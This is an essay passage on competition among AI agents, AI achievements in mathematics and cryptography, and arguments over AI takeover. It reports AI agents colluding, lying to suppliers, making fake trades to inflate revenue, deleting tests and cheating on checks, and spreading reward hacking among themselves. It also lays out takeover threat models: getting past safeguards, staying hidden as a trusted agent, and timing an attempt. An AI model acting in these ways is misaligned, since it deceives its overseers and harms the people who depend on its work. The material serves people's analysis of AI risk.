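*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 essay in Scientific American, applies the same reasoning to countries. In its example, AI runs two states where people no longer contribute much to the economy. The first state devotes itself to its people's every wish, while the second spends less on them and more on resources and technology. If the two start out equal, and the first grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%, the second will be about 2.7 times as large after one century and 130 times as large after five.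 According to the essay, the second state might then take over the first, and eventually get rid of its own people too. This could happen even if neither state's AI hated people or wanted to dominate them.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in their paper *The selfish machine?*, and Boudry (2025) summarises their argument in *The Selfish Machine*. They agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but dogs do too, and most dogs are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive ones reproduce. Selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Boudry defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this definition AI systems are still domesticated.

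Boudry also denies that ruthless competition between companies has to produce ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Even rival armies have no use for a weapon that might turn on its owner. But Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent AIs compete without human control, with the most aggressive ones surviving and reproducing, could be very dangerous.

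Every copy of an AI needs chips, so whoever decides what runs on them is like a dog breeder. If AIs earned their own money and rented computers for their own copies, they would be closer to feral animals. A company can also hand over control gradually by letting an AI choose which models to train and run and approving its choices without checking them.

Breeders are also limited because, as Darwin wrote in a passage Boudry quotes, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see that a dog bites, but an AI that behaves well only when someone is watching could pass every test its developers set. Plane crashes are also obvious, whereas the victim of a careful deception may never discover it. Human selection therefore protects much better against obvious aggression than against hidden dishonesty.

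### AI agents in business

Several experiments have tested AI agents against each other. The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents, usually four at a time, operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and has to close if it can't pay for ten days in a row. The agents order stock, set prices, watch their rivals' prices and can email one another.

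Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, compared how 12 models did alone and against rivals in the arena. The average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with rivals. Nine of the 12 models earned less with rivals, and the largest drops were among the most capable models.

Newer models show the same pattern. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports each model's average final balance over six solo games and over four arena games in which the three competed.

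| Model | Alone | With rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games, so being better than its rivals helped. But its earnings also fell the most compared with playing alone. Part of that drop would happen with any rivals, because they take some of the customers.

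A better agent can also gain at its suppliers' expense. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 days of a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. It tested eight models by having each run one roaster while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. As the tested roaster, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, but with only three runs each, that gap could be chance. The next best model earned $5,577. Three models did worse than a simple fixed-rule program.

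Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid about $4 a kilogram for its coffee, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Its offers averaged 15% below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2–9% for the others. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead came largely from paying farmers less, not from creating more value. Even so, it earned only about half of what they optimistically estimate a roaster could have made.

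*Market-Bench* (2026), which had 20 agents trade in one market, describes the outcome as "winner-take-most". However, Li and colleagues found no sign that more capable models aimed more of their lies, threats or manipulation at weaker ones. The two findings are compatible because a good negotiator can take most of the profit without lying or making threats.

Real markets have been harder for AI agents. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. In early December 2026, its page listed 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and were all losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of how they will do in a year. But unlike the agents that run simulated vending machines, these agents start out unknown to customers and have to compete with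 established human businesses.

### Cartels

The two drink sellers could escape their price war by agreeing to charge $3 each. If they shared the customers equally, each would make $100 a day. But a seller who secretly charged $2.90 would take all 100 customers and make $190 that day. If the other seller then resumed the price war, the cheater would gain $90 once and lose about $100 every day after that. A cartel can therefore last if its members care about the future and quickly notice cheating, and more intelligent agents might be better at both.

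AI agents have tried to collude in simulated markets. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an arena in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

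That change supports Boudry's view that developers can breed unwanted behaviour out of a model, although Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It also earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone ($9,235 against $11,182), which might support Hendrycks's fear that good behaviour reduces earnings. However, GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol did lie, and earned less. A handful of models that differ in many ways can't settle whether the market rewards dishonesty, but an honest model could still earn the most in this game.

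### Would copies cooperate?

Copies of one model might find it easier to cooperate with each other. Suppose two identical copies play the Hawk-Dove game with the same information, and each can predict that the other will make the same choice. Each gets −1 on average if both play hawk, and 1 if both play dove. They don't need an agreement to play dove, because neither can cheat without the other doing the same. A million such copies could act as a single competitor.

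This reasoning depends on the copies being in the same position and wanting the same outcome. Two copies instructed to maximise their own firm's profit have the same program but conflicting goals. In CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 bargained down the prices of farmers played by the same model, with a slightly lower setting for how long to think. Li and colleagues also found no clear difference in how honestly agents treated models from their own developer and models from other developers.

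Copies did work together when it served both their goals. In another CoffeeBench experiment, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their jobs unless they made $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed fake trades to the other. In one run with two copies of GPT-6 Astra, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so each could report $30,000 in revenue.

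The two copies made trades of this kind in all three runs. So did GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from another company. Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in on two of three runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target. The agents therefore didn't need to be copies to collude, and one honest agent was enough to stop a scheme that required two. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, also stopped the inflated trades.

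Copies that shared a goal would still have trouble coordinating. Takahashi points out that when a network fails, its separated parts must either wait for each other or act without information about the others. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that beats one copy of KataGo will probably beat them all. The same trick is less likely to beat every model in a varied group.

Even if the copies cooperated perfectly, they would still compete with people and other AIs, and opponents might join forces against a large group. Competition would stop constraining the copies only if they had a decisive lead over everyone else, or if all the other powerful AIs had reasons to join them.

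### What AI rivalry would mean for people

Competition among AIs would help people in some ways. Rival sellers have to lower their prices, and an AI that refuses to collude can report the AI that proposed it. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a shorter version of Boudry's essay, suggests that docile superintelligent AIs could protect people from hostile intelligences elsewhere in the universe. They might also protect people from a hostile AI on Earth if they weren't too far behind it. At the current pace of progress, they would have a reasonable chance if they were a few months behind.

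But rivalry among AIs doesn't protect people by itself, because AIs can compete with each other and still all harm people. AIs have a reason to treat people well if they need something from people, such as customers' money, a permit or a supply of chips. The Scientific American essay therefore advises people to stay economically useful. That may be difficult if AIs become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Owning the chips and power stations might then give people more bargaining power than their labour does.

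The essay also suggests that people might survive in a niche of their own, as bacteria did after animals evolved. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so they wouldn't compete with people for everything, but farms and solar panels both need sunlit land, and homes and data centres both need electricity. Where these are scarce, competitive exclusion could still threaten people. The essay suggests that AIs might be persuaded to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people, but this would work only if they found that easier than taking what they needed here.

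## Obstacles that deployed AI systems have and have not overcome

The successes of deployed AI systems are better evidence of what a superintelligence could overcome than their failures are. If a current system gets past an obstacle, a superintelligence with the same means could too. If a current system fails, a superintelligence might still succeed, so we need to know why the system failed. It may not have known what to do, or it may have known but lacked the machine, permit or time to do it.

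### Open problems in mathematics

Better thinking should help most in mathematics, where the program Lean can check a proof line by line. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spaced.

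Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single case is enough to refute a general statement.

Two of the results concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under simple limits. For example, a baker with 50 kg of flour and ten hours of oven time might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make. The possible plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges until no neighbouring corner is better.

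How long this takes depends partly on how far apart two corners can be. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions can be joined by a path of at most n − d edges. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, matching this limit. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs a longer path. His result left open the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the distance never grows faster than some fixed power of n and d.

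In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls asking an open online collaboration in 2010 whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. In 2015 he put the sunflower conjecture, which concerns overlapping sets, to another collaboration. Neither group found an answer. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released answers to both questions: the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false and the sunflower conjecture is true. Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these results support the search claim, at least in mathematics.

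The Hirsch result also means that a simplex method that stops only at exact corners can't be fast in every case. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that working software doesn't follow that rule. One common trick is to shift the limits slightly before starting, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with this trick always finishes in polynomial time. The smallest polyhedron in OpenAI's construction also has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, far more than any practical problem.

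On the same day, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming. Earlier methods with a guaranteed polynomial running time needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm doesn't, and researchers had been looking for one like it for decades.

### The problems that stayed open

Companies announce solutions more readily than failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten solutions that each cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%.

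OpenAI's October release contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

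The results were cheap, even counting the failures. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate its cost at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it got a result.

The other 94% is weak evidence of a barrier, because some of those problems may have no proof and others may just need more than three hours. OpenAI's best-known result in October, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from its standard procedure and probably took far more computing. Understanding AI reported in August that OpenAI had tried and failed to solve the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had concluded then that AI couldn't prove the hypothesis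 would have been wrong within four months.

A proof can take much longer to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

### Codes that people built to resist attack

A mathematical conjecture stays the same however many people attack it, but a cipher's designer can switch to a different problem if the first turns out to be easy. RSA, one of the most common ways of protecting data online, relies on the fact that it is hard to find the two primes that were multiplied to make a large number, and harder still when the number is longer.

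The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. On 19 September, Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published its two 135-digit prime factors (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two primes.

Claude saved engineers a lot of work by adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The calculation still needed about 30 GPU-years of computing over ten days, or about 1,100 chips running at once, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

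Most current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. The anonymous website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the standard formula for the best known factoring method to estimate that a key of that length is about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. That would take a million GPUs about a million years. By the same formula, an old 1,024-bit key needs only about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, which 10,000 GPUs could do in about a month. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have since made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper.

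Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, while the owner's computer takes only about eight times as long to use it. No realistic advantage in computing power could overcome that difference. But the calculation assumes that the attacker uses the best publicly known method, and nobody has proved that a much faster one doesn't exist.

AI has already found previously unknown weaknesses in codes, possibly including this one. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had revealed mathematical flaws, present from the start, in some of the codes now used online. The companies reported the flaws to the US government but do not publicly identify the affected systems. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They plan to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their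 own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

The replacements are "post-quantum" codes, designed to resist future quantum computers. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some such lattices, found by an internal Claude model. The number of steps the attack needs is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the lattice gets larger.

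Suppose breaking a code of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling n from 512 to 1,024 then multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits. If a quasi-polynomial attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps instead, the same doubling multiplies the work by only 2¹⁹, or about half a million, so the defender still gains from a larger code, but far less.

A panel of cryptographers explains in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes used in the US standards, the attack for now needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. It also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remains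 confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*).

The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, though it doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It recommends combining two codes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing in the next decade, the chance that both would fail would be 0.25%. The panel also recommends building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken code.

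Ordinary software is much easier to break than a good cipher. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed*, counts newly published flaws that let someone without a login break into a business's internet-facing systems. There were about 126 a quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026. However, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the number of flaws attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

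The gap exists partly because defenders found and reported many of the new flaws. Saxe points out that Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple have prevented mass exploitation despite the surge, but they spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year to do it. Organisations that take months to install available fixes are in a much worse position.

### Code that never reaches a user

Programmers now write code much faster with AI, but the amount of finished software has grown far less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

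One possible reason is that someone has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it, and these steps may not have sped up much. Programmers may also have used AI on less important work, or put more into each release.

Downloads didn't rise to match either. Companies could remove the reviewing bottleneck by trusting AI with more of the work, but downloads still might not rise, because people have only so much time to try new programs and developers who all write more software are competing for the same users.

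### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

New drugs go through slower steps. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 trials test it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded, well above the usual rate for the industry. Four of the ten that had completed phase 2 had succeeded, which is about average. Ten trials are too few to rule out a real improvement, but a plausible explanation for the difference is that phase 1 mainly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule, and AI can help to design the molecule. Phase 2 also tests whether the drug works, which depends on whether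 its target drives the disease, and a better molecule won't help if nobody knows that.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of AI in drug discovery, because AI helped to choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

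Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, and then almost four years to get the first results from a trial of that drug. Even if AI had found the candidate instantly, the whole process would have been only about 1.4 times as fast.

Still, a slow trial only delays a drug that works. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus and Schrödinger designed using physics simulations and machine learning, has got further. Takeda, which now owns it, announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in phase 3. At that time no drug designed by AI from the start was on the market, but most such drugs had entered trials only in the previous few years, so we can't yet infer much about how many will eventually succeed.

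A superintelligence could probably shorten drug development by choosing better targets and dropping bad candidates sooner. It might also persuade regulators to accept smaller trials, but it would usually still have to wait to find out whether patients live longer.

### Finding a way by breaking the rules

Some obstacles are only rules. An agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests can fix the program or delete the tests. In the model of reachable outcomes, a rule that nobody enforces doesn't remove any of the agent's options, so it matters only if the agent chooses to follow it. Someone who considers only the permitted methods will therefore underestimate what an AI can do.

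The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. It published the results in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

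The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Training probably explains much of the difference. Even an agent with only a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Cheating works best when the obstacle is somebody's check, such as a test or a safety inspection. It wouldn't have helped Weis, because false factors don't multiply to the right number. Faking a trial wouldn't make a drug work either, but it might help an AI that only wanted permission to sell the drug. Whether cheating counts as overcoming an obstacle therefore depends on the AI's goal.

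AI agents also learn from each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents also cheated on new tasks afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

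This makes it risky to rely on agents to check each other's work. Suppose a fraud needs all ten agents in a team to go along with it, and each has a 2% chance of cheating. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cheat is about one in 10¹⁷. If the first agent cheats and each of the others then has a 94% chance of copying it, the chance is about 1%. In the simulated coffee trade, one honest roaster stopped a fraud that needed two. Vaid's results suggest that an honest agent may not stay honest after watching its teammates get away with cheating, so it may be safer to have their work checked by an agent that never sees this happen.

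## Whether an AI takeover needs a way past every obstacle

An AI would need only one working route to take over the world, however many others failed. The best-known argument that a superintelligence would succeed is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has six main steps.

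1. Some company will eventually build a superintelligence unless governments prevent it.
2. It will have goals its developers didn't intend, because they train AI systems without being able to read or set their goals directly.
3. Whatever its goals are, it will probably seek resources and control, because these help with almost anything.
4. At least one route to control will be open to it, even if people have closed many others.
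5. It will find that route and succeed before anyone can stop it.
6. People will die, either because they could interfere with its plans or because it will use the land, energy and materials they need.

Steps 1 and 2 are about what people will build, and step 3 is about what the AI will try to do. In the book's online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence* compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations who nearly all stop for fuel. Step 4 applies the goal claim to the goal of controlling the world, and step 5 relies on the search claim. No step relies on the strong claim, so proving that a superintelligence can't forecast the weather six weeks ahead, or win Hoel's chess game with only a king and pawns, would not weaken the argument.

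Step 4 is harder to defend than the general claim about goals. A superintelligence might be able to reach most goals but still fail to take over, because billions of people would resist it. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents might also oppose a takeover.

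Yudkowsky and Soares expect better technology to decide the conflict, which they compare to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI explains that an AI might get so far ahead by thinking faster. A mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's would do almost 200 years of thinking in a week. But if a person would spend a tenth of those 200 years waiting for experiments, the same progress would still take the AI about 20 years. MIRI expects a fast thinker to work like the designers of a space probe, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are expensive. Nobody knows how much of the waiting the AI could avoid, but avoiding 90% would cut the work to about two years, and avoiding 99% would cut it to about ten weeks.

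### Ten routes and ten steps

People who fear an AI takeover tend to count the routes an AI could try, while sceptics tend to count the steps it would have to complete. If an AI has ten independent routes to control, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If it has a single route with ten steps, and an 80% chance of managing each, the chance that it manages all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

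Kraus counts steps in the story Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells about an AI called Sable. Sable has to get past its developer's safeguards, the company's security and the security of biology laboratories, among other things, and people could strengthen each of these. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example, and any story with that many details is unlikely to come true exactly. MIRI thinks people could list a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still have listed only a small fraction of them.

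Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, and the results change completely if they aren't.

| | Independent chances | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten routes at 10% each, one needed | 65% | 10% |
| Ten steps at 80% each, all needed | 11% | 80% |

The 80% would be right if, for example, there were an 80% chance that the AI was capable enough for every step and a 20% chance that it was capable enough for none. Sceptics who treat many small risks of failure as independent can therefore make a takeover look much less likely than it is. A takeover is also more likely if the AI can retry steps. With a second, independent attempt at each step, its chance per step rises to 96%, and its chance of managing all ten rises to 66%.

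The routes probably aren't independent either. Suppose they all require the AI to keep its computers running after people try to stop it, and there is a 20% chance that it can. If each route works half the time when the computers stay on, each still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of the ten works is about 20% instead of 65%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 20%. If an AI depends on human-run power stations and chip factories, its routes share several conditions like this.

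One failed attempt could also prevent later ones. If the AI tries its ten routes one after another, and each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut down for good, its overall chance of success falls from 65% to 18%. MIRI suggests that the AI could try many routes at once, which would leave people less time to react to the first failure. But preparing many routes at once would also give people more to notice beforehand.

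People who want to prevent a takeover gain more from controlling a condition that every route requires than from blocking routes one by one, because that control also blocks routes nobody has thought of. One example is a limit on how far an AI's chips can run without human approval, provided the AI can't get around it.

The same arithmetic applies to humanity's defences. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways people could survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban the research that would make it that powerful, its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any systems that would do so. Any one of these is enough. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. But a race between companies or countries could make a ban, careful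 training and close supervision fail together, which would make the risk much higher.

### A lone agent or a trusted one

Critics often imagine an AI that starts with almost nothing and faces all of humanity at once, as in Hoel's game Conquer the World. Defenders of the takeover argument expect the AI to avoid open conflict until it is strong enough to win, and meanwhile to earn money, find human allies and accept any authority people give it. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could gain such wealth and allies without being superintelligent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly imagine millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons.

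People already give machines serious authority. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) mentions guided missiles and the trading programs that contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. It also cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders had been killed. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to give the final order.

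In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives reasons why an AI might gain authority slowly. Its wages would normally go to its owners, and it might have no right to hold property. Employers would also have reason to avoid a worker whose goals they couldn't check. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across an ocean. The person today is more powerful because of what society provides, which society could withhold from an AI.

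Grace also doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than a person could quickly develop better weapons than a whole society could. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. This objection is strong if the AI is a single system slightly above human level, but much weaker if it is a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms large groups of experts, or a million copies of a lesser AI.

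The first difference between the two pictures is what people would notice. The lone agent loses because everyone knows there is a conflict, while the trusted agent must go years without anyone discovering its intentions. If the trusted agent had 1,000 copies, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of revealing those intentions, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63% within one year and 95% within three.

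But people might notice and do nothing. Companies still sell AI agents that cheat in safety tests, and one more lapse might look like an ordinary fault. MIRI points out that even a developer who recognised the danger and stopped could not make its rivals stop. Kraus is more hopeful, and suggests using cheap AI models to monitor more capable ones. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the book suspects an AI of causing the pandemic, in a world where Sable can already prove the Riemann hypothesis. Organisations such as METR already evaluate real AI systems, which is more caution than the book's story allows for, though nobody knows whether it would be enough.

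The trusted agent also faces time pressure. The book's supplement says that a superintelligence would have an urgent deadline because people might build a rival, and that this could force it to act too early. Developers might also retrain or replace it. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and an 80% chance if it can still act in three years, but each year there is a 50% chance that it loses the opportunity. It has a 12.5% chance of still being able to act after three years, so its overall chance of success if it waits is also 10%. Waiting improves its chances only if it grows stronger faster than its position becomes less secure.

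The trusted-agent picture is more realistic about cooperation. A company that profits from an AI, or a government that relies on one in a war, has a strong reason not to switch it off. The lone-agent picture assumes that all of humanity would unite against the AI, and humanity has rarely united against anything. But most people who cooperate with an AI will want something in return, and many will stop once they realise it threatens them. The trusted agent would therefore need to keep their help until it could manage without them. Managing without them would at present mean building its own power and chip industries.

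### Conquerors with small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo examines three cases where small forces took huge territories. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell little more than two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

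Kokotajlo, who claims no expertise as a historian, doesn't think better weapons fully explain these conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo believes the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, largely because Spain and Portugal had done this kind of thing before. An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to take over. It might also work through people, advising one human side in a conflict with another and ending up in charge.

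Historians give much of the credit to the conquerors' allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards were about 1% of the army. Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* puts the Spaniards at a few thousand by the end of the 75-day siege, still far fewer than their allies. The historian Matthew Restall goes further and sees the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives", according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

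This makes Cortés a better example of a small force recruiting a large one than of a small force defeating an empire by itself. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the groups that had helped them. A divided humanity might offer an AI similar opportunities. But the Tlaxcalans could not have known how many more Spaniards would follow, whereas people have been debating the danger of AI for years.

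Disease is the other disputed cause. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac that year, and the Inca empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés still had to fight a huge army for the city, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history hadn't changed this overall view.

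Kokotajlo also denies choosing only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden, which controlled the entrance to the Red Sea. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds more successes, including the Norman conquest of England and Europe's division of Africa. These successes show that small forces have sometimes taken over much larger societies, but we can't estimate how often to expect that without counting the failures.

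### When a takeover isn't worth the risk

An AI that could take over might have no good reason to try. Grace gives the example of wanting a good romance. Ruling the universe might help a little, but it would take so much effort that nobody considers it as a way to find a partner. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes a similar point about parents, who need some money and influence to look after their children but don't always benefit from having more.

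Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the AI could get peacefully. Suppose an AI would get 95% of what it wants by trading with people, everything if it took over, and nothing if it tried and failed. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95%, so even the AI with ten independent routes and a 65% chance should keep trading. If trade would get it only 1% of what it wants, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt.

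The dispute is therefore partly about how much an AI would want. The book's supplement predicts that a superintelligence would have a huge number of strange goals, some of which no amount of resources could fully satisfy. MIRI also doubts that peaceful trade would last, pointing out that people stopped keeping most of their horses once cars could do the work. Grace thinks training may produce goals that are close enough to human ones, or that concern only the near future. An AI's goals don't determine whether it can overcome obstacles, but they matter for the takeover argument because an AI with modest goals may never try to take over, even if it could.

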